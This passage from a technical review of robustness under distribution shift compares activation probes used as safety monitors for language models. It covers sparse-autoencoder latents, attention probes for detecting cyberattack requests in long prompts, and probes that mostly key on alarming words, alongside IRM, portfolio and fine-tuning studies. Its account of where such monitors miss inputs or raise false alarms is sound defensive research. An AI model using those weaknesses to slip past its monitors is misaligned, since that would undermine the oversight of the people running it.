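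The autoencoder probes also brought no average gain when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were randomly wrong. They looked better, winning on 19.6% of 60 datasets, when they could use every token of a prompt and the baselines could use only the last one. That share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token.

The autoencoder did have one success with faulty labels. A quarter of the labels in a standard grammar dataset were wrong, according to the majority vote of three language models. A single autoencoder latent matched the corrected labels on the mislabelled sentences more often than logistic regression did, though the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences.

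### Results on answerability and synthetic data

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information available. The training data were passages paired with questions about them. On held-out examples of the same kind, linear probes reached about 0.9 accuracy and the best single latents about 0.8.

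Results on new kinds of questions were mixed. Both approaches did well on equations, some of which contained an undefined variable. A few latents did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions about passages. The autoencoder contained good latents for all three datasets, but choosing latents by their performance on the training data failed to find them. IRM had the same model-selection problem in DomainBed.

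"Simple" is ambiguous in this comparison. A probe on one autoencoder latent learns only a scale and an offset, while the linear probe learns thousands of weights. But the autoencoder probe, despite its simpler final step, needs a large pretrained network to supply the latent. Adding more latents improved accuracy on familiar questions, but on new ones, probes with more latents did no better than the best single latent.

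Autoencoders may do poorly because real networks don't represent concepts as directions in the way autoencoders assume. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests this explanation, though not under distribution shift, using artificial activations made by adding together 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. It scores detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression on the 4,096 most common features. Autoencoders therefore fell short even when their main assumption was true. But some of logistic regression's lead comes from having labels for every feature, while the autoencoders trained without any.

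### When inputs become much longer

Linear probes can also fail badly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of these probes only on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

Their basic linear probe averages a score over all $n$ tokens:

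$$f_{\text{linear}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j$$

In a very long input, the average dilutes the signal from the few tokens that matter. An attention probe passes each token's activations through a small network, giving $y_j$, and learns which tokens deserve more weight. With one set of weights, its score is

$$f_{\text{attention}}=\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

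The full version adds up several such scores. Kramár and colleagues' rolling attention probe computes the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Their MultiMax probe keeps the highest score of any single token.

The table shows error rates in per cent. The overall error covers nine test sets, including multi-turn conversations, and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

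| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
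| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The linear probe with a moving average missed few long attacks, so the main cause of the failure was the plain average rather than linearity. But this probe raised false alarms on more than one in eight ordinary long prompts, which would make it useless in practice. The rolling attention probe kept both kinds of error low on long prompts without training on any.

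Adding long prompts to the training data made an ordinary attention probe about as good as the more elaborate probes, but training took 22 times as much compute. The main comparison doesn't include a linear probe trained on long prompts, so it doesn't show whether the same data would have made this simplest design perform well too.

Improving the probe's design reduced error much more than picking the best training run. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best of these on validation data lowered the overall error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while moving from the plain linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9. No design was best on every kind of input. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of their probe beat all the language models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks ahead of it in their main table.

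Combining a probe with a language model can also lower error. When the rolling attention probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a pair can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving because the error bars are wide.

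### Which training data help

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied training data while keeping the probe fixed. The probe applies a linear map to each token and takes a weighted average of the results. The three tasks were detecting high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. With training data from the same sources as the test data, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on all three tasks.

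Developers often lack suitable training data, so they ask a language model to write examples. The probe for instruction following averaged only 0.71 when trained on 590 examples written from a general description. A linear map was evidently enough for the task, but the probe lacked suitable training data.

Checkervarty then trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds.

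| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic conversations | AUROC on other kinds, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A reply can fail to follow an instruction in many unrelated ways, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document the user supplied. Training a probe on one kind of failure does little to help it detect another, so variety in the training data matters more for detecting these failures than for detecting high-stakes situations.

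### Comparing activations with reference examples

Another approach changes what the probe receives. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a few hundred reference examples, called anchors, and describe each new input by its angle to every anchor. If $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, the coordinate for anchor $a_i$ is

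$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}$$

A probe trained on these angles uses the raw activations only indirectly. Bakker and Louizos compared it with a linear probe on a single layer of the same language model. They trained both probes on one dataset and tested them on a related one.

On trivia questions, where the probe had to predict the correct option, the anchored probe outperformed the linear probe for every pair of datasets, by up to 13.1 AUROC points. In predicting whether the model would solve a maths problem, it scored 75.3 and the linear probe 63.0 when the problems changed from competition questions to school-level ones. Between two sets of safety prompts it did no better, averaging 77.9 against the linear probe's 78.3. The anchors may have covered the new safety data poorly. In one direction, from curated prompts to real conversations,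 the new examples lay further from the nearest anchor.

Part of the gain may come from using all layers, since the linear baseline used only one, at a fixed depth. A linear probe on all layers would help show how much, but the main comparison doesn't include one. On the maths problems, the anchored probe was already 3.9 points better without any shift.

The anchors have a clearer advantage when the language model changes. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained independently but have activation vectors of the same length. Linear probes moved between them performed no better than chance, while anchored probes transferred strongly. But on GPT-OSS-20B, anchored probes for maths reached only 52.4, compared with about 78.5 for newly trained probes.

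A plain linear probe can be enough if the new model was derived from the old one. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that developers had trained further, either as chat models or to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

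In a simple geometric model, a probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes when the direction separating them rotates by $\theta$. That would be 82% to 86% for the four reasoning models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't reduce the separation.

### Non-linear probes

A linear probe can't represent a case where two activation numbers matter only in combination. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such combinations with a polynomial:

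$$s=b+w\cdot z+\sum_{k=2}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{k,r}\,(z\cdot u_{k,r})^k$$

Here $z$ is the average activation over the prompt. The first two terms form a linear probe, and each higher power adds more complicated interactions. A developer can compute the higher terms only for prompts where the linear terms don't give a clear answer.

The table compares the F1 scores, in per cent, of the linear probe and a fifth-order polynomial on a large dataset of harmful and harmless prompts.

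| Language model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scored higher on all four models, by an average of 1.3 points on validation data and 0.9 points on test data. Oldfield and colleagues don't present this as a test of shift, but the two sets probably differ, because the validation examples are a random part of the training set and every probe scored about ten points or more lower on the test set. If so, most of the loss from that shift remained whichever probe they used. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe's lead almost disappeared.

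### Does a probe detect more than the words?

An even simpler baseline ignores activations and classifies the text. Harmful and harmless requests often use different vocabulary, so a probe may be detecting little more than keywords. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which classifiers based on word counts detected malicious requests as well as probes did, but both failed on new data.

He therefore trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, a safe request may ask how to "kill" a computer process. His text-only baseline is a logistic regression on counts of short character sequences. He tested both classifiers on types of XSTest prompts absent from training, and then on OR-Bench, an independent set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

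| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The probes beat the text classifier on both sets, but on OR-Bench the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. All four probes dropped more than the text classifier but still scored higher, so choosing the method with the smaller drop would again mean choosing the worse one. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary requests but about a third of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous. They had partly learned to detect alarming language, even though XSTest was designed to prevent this.

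The alarm threshold didn't carry over either. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Kantamneni and colleagues found an even more superficial cue in a dataset of human and machine-written text. A latent that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop. The autoencoder helped them notice this, but they could also find it by running an ordinary linear probe on other text and checking where its score was highest.

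A language model computes its activations from the text, so a probe beating word counts doesn't show that the activations contain information missing from the text. A prompted language model, like a word-count classifier, works from the text alone. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error but cost more than 10,000 times as much as a probe.

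## Why does the simpler method sometimes win, and when should it lose?

A simpler method can win under shift because it ignores a cue that later fails, needs fewer estimates from limited data, avoids a penalty that hurts more than it helps, or leaves good pretrained features unchanged. Each of these advantages can reverse, and whether it does depends more on the new data and the amount of training data than on the method's complexity. This is partly why a very large pretrained network can be more robust than a simpler method.

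### Cues that fade or reverse

Suppose a label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a model sees two cues:

$$x_1=y+\varepsilon_1,\qquad x_2=a\,y+\varepsilon_2$$

The noise terms are independent and normal, with variance 1. In training $a=1$, so the cues are equally informative, and the best rule adds them up and predicts the sign of the sum. The sum has mean $(1+a)y$ and variance 2, so the rule is right with probability

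$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+a}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A rule that uses only $x_1$ is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, whatever happens to $a$. The table also includes a compromise that gives the second cue half the weight of the first.

| Rule | Training, $a=1$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=0$ | $a=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, equal weights | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
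| Both cues, half weight on the second | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| Stable cue only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

At $a=0$ the second cue is pure noise, and including it lowers accuracy by eight points. At $a=-1$ it cancels the stable cue completely. But using both cues is better whenever $a$ exceeds $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, so the second cue can lose more than half its strength before including it hurts accuracy. Halving the second cue's weight lowers training accuracy by only 1.1 points and limits the damage if that cue fails.

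ERM, the ordinary method, uses both cues here, so it beats a method that discards unstable cues when the shift is mild but loses when an unstable cue nearly disappears or reverses. Waterbirds on land are close to the case $a=-1$, because their background suggests the wrong class. Models with all the features also did better out of distribution in Nastl and Hardt's tabular tests, evidently because the extra columns stayed predictive enough to help.

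A developer can't use training data from a single source to determine which case to expect. When $a=1$, the two cues have the same relation to the label, so no algorithm can distinguish them without further information.

### Too much to estimate

A flexible method can also lose because it has to estimate more from the same data. For example, when an investor spreads money over $N$ assets, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ contains the assets' expected returns above the risk-free rate and $\Sigma$ contains their variances and covariances. With 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. The simple alternative, the $1/N$ rule, puts the same amount into every asset and estimates nothing.

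*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared the $1/N$ rule, which gives every asset equal weight, with 14 models, including several designed to reduce estimation error. It scored the methods partly by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better than $1/N$. For assets resembling US stocks, the paper calculated that the optimized portfolios would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat $1/N$ with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

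A formula in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) helps explain these figures. Let $S$ be the best Sharpe ratio anyone could achieve with full knowledge of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. With $T$ months of data, and $N$ and $T$ both large, a portfolio built from the estimates achieves roughly this share of it:

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{1-N/T}{1+(N/T)/S^2}}$$

Yuan and Zhou assume a monthly $S$ of 0.144, close to that of the S&P 500, and assume that equal weights achieve 85% of it. With 25 assets, the estimated portfolio then needs 3,205 months of data to match equal weights. With 120 months, a common choice in these studies, the formula gives the estimated portfolio only 27% of $S$.

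Equal weights do well partly because they can be close to the best weights. Yuan and Zhou prove that the $1/N$ rule approaches the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows, if one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out. The rule also avoids estimation error, but so does any fixed rule, and one that suited the problem badly would still do poorly.

Optimization beats the simpler method when there is enough to gain from it. If $S$ were 0.5 instead of 0.144, the same 25 assets and 120 months would give 66% instead of 27%. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and found that each method won in some cases. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios after transaction costs. The last column gives the optimized portfolio's score on the data used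 to set its weights.

| Dataset | Assets | Equal weights | Optimized, later data | Optimized, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industries | 11 | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.547 |
| S&P sectors | 11 | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.486 |
| Countries | 9 | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.273 |
| Market, size and value portfolios | 3 | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.171 |
| Size and value groups, with the market | 21 | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.479 |
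| The same groups, with four factors | 24 | 0.194 | 0.422 | 0.695 |

The plain optimized portfolio won on the two datasets with the most assets, though only one of those leads was statistically significant. The number of estimates is therefore not enough to predict which method will win without also knowing how much optimizing could gain. More strategies beat equal weights on at least one dataset than in the original study, but none beat them significantly on every dataset.

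Estimation error occurs even without shift, but drift makes it harder to reduce, because the extra years of data an investor would need may describe a market that no longer exists. Gelmini and Uberti also tried estimating from all the data available at each date, and still found no strategy that systematically beat equal weights. Another option is to estimate less. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) treats estimation error as a reason to hold fewer assets, although in theory having more assets to choose from can only help. Yuan and Zhou mixed equal weights with an estimated portfolio, and the mix beat equal weights alone when the number of assets was small relative to the months of data.

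### Penalties that cost more than they save

The penalty in a method such as CORAL or IRM can do harm even when it works as intended. The risk on new data $Q$ is the risk on the training distribution $P$ plus the gap between them:

$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big]$$

The penalty is meant to shrink the bracketed term. If it raises $R_P(f)$ by more than it shrinks that term, the model gets worse on the new data as well as the old. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) found signs of this in published results on WILDS. CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine problems, but ERM performed better out of distribution on seven of the nine.

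Their remedy is to apply the penalty only where it doesn't hurt the fit:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}L(\theta')$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so the penalty still has something to choose between. In practice, the algorithm lets each update differ from the ordinary one by an amount that shrinks during training. Sener and Koltun report significant improvements when they applied this to CORAL, Fish and VREx, which supports their explanation, because the penalties stayed the same and only their effect on the fit changed.

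The remedy fails in the two-cue example. Using only the stable cue raises the training error from 7.9% to 15.9%, so the constraint rules out the only model that would still work after a reversal. Sener and Koltun accept this limit and offer the method only for problems where a single model can do well on both the old and new domains. If a misleading cue is strong enough, a robust model has to fit the training data less well.

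In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) studied how the penalties affect a network's features. They trained new classifiers on the features to separate several possible causes of error. For example, the features may no longer distinguish the classes in the new domain, or they may still do so but need a different classifier. On Camelyon17, the tissue images, making features more alike across hospitals was associated with worse features for the unseen hospital. On Colored MNIST, most methods made features alike across the training domains but not in the new one. Keeping the features fixed and working only on the classifier significantly improved generalization, even with very basic algorithms.

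### Too few domains to show what is stable

IRM should be able to solve the two-cue problem with two training domains. If $a=1$ in one and $a=0.5$ in the other, the best weight on the second cue differs between them, so IRM's constraint rules that cue out. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model whose simplest case is the two-cue problem. The model has any number of stable features and $d_e$ unstable ones, with unlimited data from each of $E$ domains. If the inputs are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the right predictor when $E>d_e$, apart from a few degenerate cases. When $E\le d_e$, its best solution relies on unstable features.

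Adding a third cue to the example shows why. Suppose the second and third cues have strengths 1 and 0.5 in one training domain, and 0.5 and 1 in the other. Each cue alone is unstable, but their sum has strength 1.5 in both domains, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. In training, the stable cue alone is 84.1% accurate, the sum alone is 85.6% accurate, and a rule that combines them is 92.8% accurate, so IRM selects the combined rule. If both unstable cues then reverse, accuracy falls to 47% for the combined rule and 14% for the sum alone. A third training domain in which both cues have strength 1 would prevent this, because the sum would have strength 2 there instead of 1.5.

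PACS provides three training domains at a time, so under this condition IRM could handle at most two unstable features, but drawings differ from photographs in many more than two ways. Colour is the only unstable feature in Colored MNIST, which is consistent with IRM's success there under oracle selection.

The result for non-linear networks is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that ignores unstable features for inputs close to the training domains and uses them for all others. On the training data it is nearly identical to the right predictor, and IRM's penalty on it shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable features grows. In a domain that is different enough, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input. If the unstable relations reverse strongly enough, almost all of its predictions are wrong. The same argument applies to related methods,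 including VREx. It removes IRM's guarantee by proving that such a solution exists and scores well on the training objective, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training finds that solution or that IRM must fail.

Even with enough training domains, IRM may not pick the invariant predictor that does best in the worst unseen domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes cases with more than one invariant predictor, where IRM picks the one that does best on the training domains.

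A more general limit comes from treating domains themselves as a sample. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume that training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains. With $n$ training domains and $m$ examples from each, they prove that every model $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$L(f)\le\hat L(f)+B_{mn}+B_n,\qquad B_k=2\mathcal R_k(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2k)}$$

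with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $L$ is the expected loss in a new domain, $\hat L$ is the training loss, and $\mathcal R_k$ measures how easily the class could fit random noise in a sample of size $k$. The loss lies between 0 and 1. With three domains of 10,000 examples each and 90% confidence, the square-root term is 0.02 in $B_{mn}$ and 2.35 in $B_n$, so the bound guarantees nothing. More examples from the same three domains would not help. Getting the square-root term in $B_n$ down to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains.

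Such bounds are often pessimistic, but this one implies that a model should be simpler, or more strongly regularized, for new domains than for new examples from old ones, because the effective sample is so small. Li and colleagues confirmed this with linear models on pretrained features. They also found that leave-one-domain-out validation was better than training-domain validation for choosing the regularization, contrary to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conclusion.

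Given their bound for ERM, a method that claims to be better in general should either learn from fewer domains or state an assumption that lets it extrapolate. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds, matching up to logarithmic factors, on the number of domains needed, which leaves little room for learning from fewer. A variant of ERM that minimizes the error on the worst training domain, much like group DRO, achieves the upper bound, so an invariance penalty could reduce the number substantially only with further assumptions.

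### Good features that training damages

Fine-tuning a pretrained network can make it worse on data unlike the new training set. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the network and fits only the last layer.

A small example shows how fine-tuning can damage a good pretrained feature. Suppose the right answer is $y=2x_1+2x_2$, and pretraining has produced the feature $h=x_1+x_2$, which is perfect apart from its scale. In all the new training examples, $x_2=0$. Linear probing learns to multiply $h$ by 2 and is right everywhere. Fine-tuning learns a multiplier $v$ and also adjusts the feature, $h=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. Since $x_2$ is always zero, $b_2$ has no effect on the training loss and stays at 1. If $v$ starts at 0, gradient descent with very small steps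 ends with $b_1\approx1.60$ and $v\approx1.25$. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly, but when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, it predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good and the new data include directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning has a higher error on the new data than linear probing at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't close the gap.

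They then tested real networks on ten shifts. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy for five of them and the average of all ten.

| Shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs to CIFAR-10.1, a close copy | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs to another collection, STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Familiar to unfamiliar types of animal (Living-17) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
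| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On familiar data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%. But linear probing won on eight of the ten shifts, losing only on the two where the new test set closely copied the old one. The sketches contribute a lot to linear probing's lead, which is still five points without them. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the test data to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, fine-tuning scored only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, so a poor choice of stopping point doesn't explain the difference. Estimation error is also an unlikely cause, because the training sets ranged from 20,000 to more than a million examples.

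The last column shows their two-step remedy, which fits the last layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. In the small example, $v$ would start at 2, so the training error would already be zero and the feature would not change. In the real networks, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than under ordinary fine-tuning. The remedy had the best average on both familiar data (85.7%) and new data, for about the same computation.

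Leaving pretrained features unchanged helps only if they suit the task. They seem to have been poor for the North American satellite images, where linear probing scored 49.1% on in-distribution data and fine-tuning scored 56.5%. With an older and weaker form of pretraining, fine-tuning could also do better than linear probing out of distribution.

### When an elaborate method should win

An elaborate method should outperform a simple one when its assumption holds in the new data, the training data contain the information it needs, and there are enough domains and examples to learn from. A method that uses group or domain labels has more information than ERM, but the labels help only if they are relevant to the shift it will face.

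Group DRO on Waterbirds meets these conditions well, because the test set has the same groups as the training set in different proportions, and every training image has a group label. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained 1,330 models from seven pretrained networks, so their results show how much depends on the algorithm and how much on the pretrained network. The table gives averages over the seven networks, with the range for ERM in the last column. GroupMix is ERM on images blended using group labels. FMoW consists of satellite images, few of them from Africa. The scores are worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon17, where they are accuracy in a new hospital.

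| Dataset | ERM with augmentation | GroupMix | Group DRO | CORAL | ERM, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.5 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 76.3–88.5 |
| FMoW | 36.6 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 34.5–39.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 85.5–93.9 |

Group DRO beat ERM by 5.5 points on Waterbirds, even though ERM was already rebalanced there by drawing equal numbers from each group. Group DRO also beat GroupMix, which uses group labels too, by 1.7 points. On the other two datasets, it was within half a point of ERM. Liu and colleagues also credit CORAL with gains on large datasets with new domains. On DomainNet, their best model overall scored 52.1%, and their best ERM model scored 49.8%.

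Changing the pretrained network moved ERM's score by 5 to 12 points, more than any change of algorithm did on average. But the two can be combined. The best result on Waterbirds, 92.6%, came from group DRO with a transformer pretrained on 14 million images.

### Is simplicity the explanation?

These methods are simple in different ways. The rule with one cue has fewer inputs, the equal-weight portfolio has nothing to estimate, ERM has no penalty, and linear probing updates few weights in a network that may be very large. We therefore can't predict how a method will handle a shift just from knowing that it is simple.

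A narrower idea holds in some cases: a method is safer when it learns less from data that misrepresent the conditions where it will be used, and relies more on broader data or a sound rule. This fits equal weights and linear probing. It also explains how a network with many millions of weights can be robust, since most of those weights come from pretraining on far more varied data. It doesn't cover Kumar and colleagues' remedy, which updates every weight and still beats linear probing, or the two-cue example, where the one-cue rule loses whenever the second cue keeps most of its strength.

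Researchers have also tried to measure simplicity by the function a network computes instead of by its number of weights. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) compares how strongly CLIP models react to coarse and fine detail in images, and treats a higher ratio of coarse to fine as a stronger preference for simple functions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for a ResNet-50 and 0.57 for the deeper ResNet-101. The transformer is not a small model, so simplicity in this sense doesn't follow from size.

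They then changed the networks' internal functions to strengthen or weaken the preference for simple functions. Networks with a stronger preference had better out-of-distribution accuracy, including on pictures from new wildlife cameras, while those with a weaker preference were more resistant to adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause an error. Earlier experiments on synthetic data, which Chang and colleagues cite, found that too strong a preference can also harm out-of-distribution accuracy. This can happen, for example, when the simplest cue is misleading, such as the background in a bird photograph.

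## Which test sets can tell a robust method from an ordinary one?

To tell a robust method from an ordinary one, a test set needs a cue that predicts the label in the training data but becomes much weaker or reverses in the test data. Ordinary training uses every cue that predicts the label, so it loses accuracy under shift only when some of those cues fail. On many popular test sets, they don't fail badly enough to matter. The models that do best on familiar data also do best on the new data, so these test sets can't show what a method gains by ignoring a misleading cue. Pretraining also complicates the choice of test set, because a pretrained model may already have been trained on data like the "new" test data.

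### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution $P$ and on shifted data $Q$, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For most shifts, the points lay close to a straight line:

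$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P)+b$$

Here $A_P$ and $A_Q$ are a model's accuracies on the two distributions, $a$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and offset, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal function $\Phi$ from the two-cue example. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as large as a step from 50% to 51%. The table gives $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in rescaled out-of-distribution accuracy that the line explains (1 is a perfect fit).

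| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a close copy | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another collection | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close copy | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
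| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, regularization, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. Gardner and colleagues found a similar trend in tabular data.

Miller and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens. Suppose each class forms a round cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the two clouds' centres by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any classifier's weights, so that movement hardly affects accuracy. Only $\alpha/\gamma$ matters, and it is the same for every linear classifier, so the plotted points lie near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The theory assumes that the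 direction of the shift is unrelated to the models, which is false when the shift reverses a cue they rely on.

### Effective robustness

If better models usually do better everywhere, a method should get credit for robustness only when it beats what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Effective robustness measures this as a model's height above the line:

$$\rho(f)=A_Q(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P(f))+b\big)$$

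The table shows three invented models and uses a line with $a=0.7$ and $b=0$. Miller and colleagues used the same slope to simulate their theory.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the line | Actual OOD accuracy | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 90.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 5.0 | +3.5 |
| C | 95.0 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 8.0 | −0.5 |

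Model A has the smallest drop, but only because it is a weak model. B is the only one above the line, though C is still the most accurate on the new data, which makes it the best choice for a developer who needs a model now. Researchers could still learn from how B was built, because the same technique might make a stronger model more accurate than C.

Pretraining doesn't always bring effective robustness. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy rose on both familiar and new data. But on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the line relating the two accuracies was the same as for networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which could help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken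 from above.

### Benchmarks that reward the misleading cue

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) see the rising line as a problem with the test data. If a benchmark contained a harmful spurious cue, a model that relied on it more would gain accuracy on familiar data and lose accuracy on new data. When the two accuracies rise together, using the cue does no visible harm, so they call such a benchmark misspecified for testing robustness to spurious cues.

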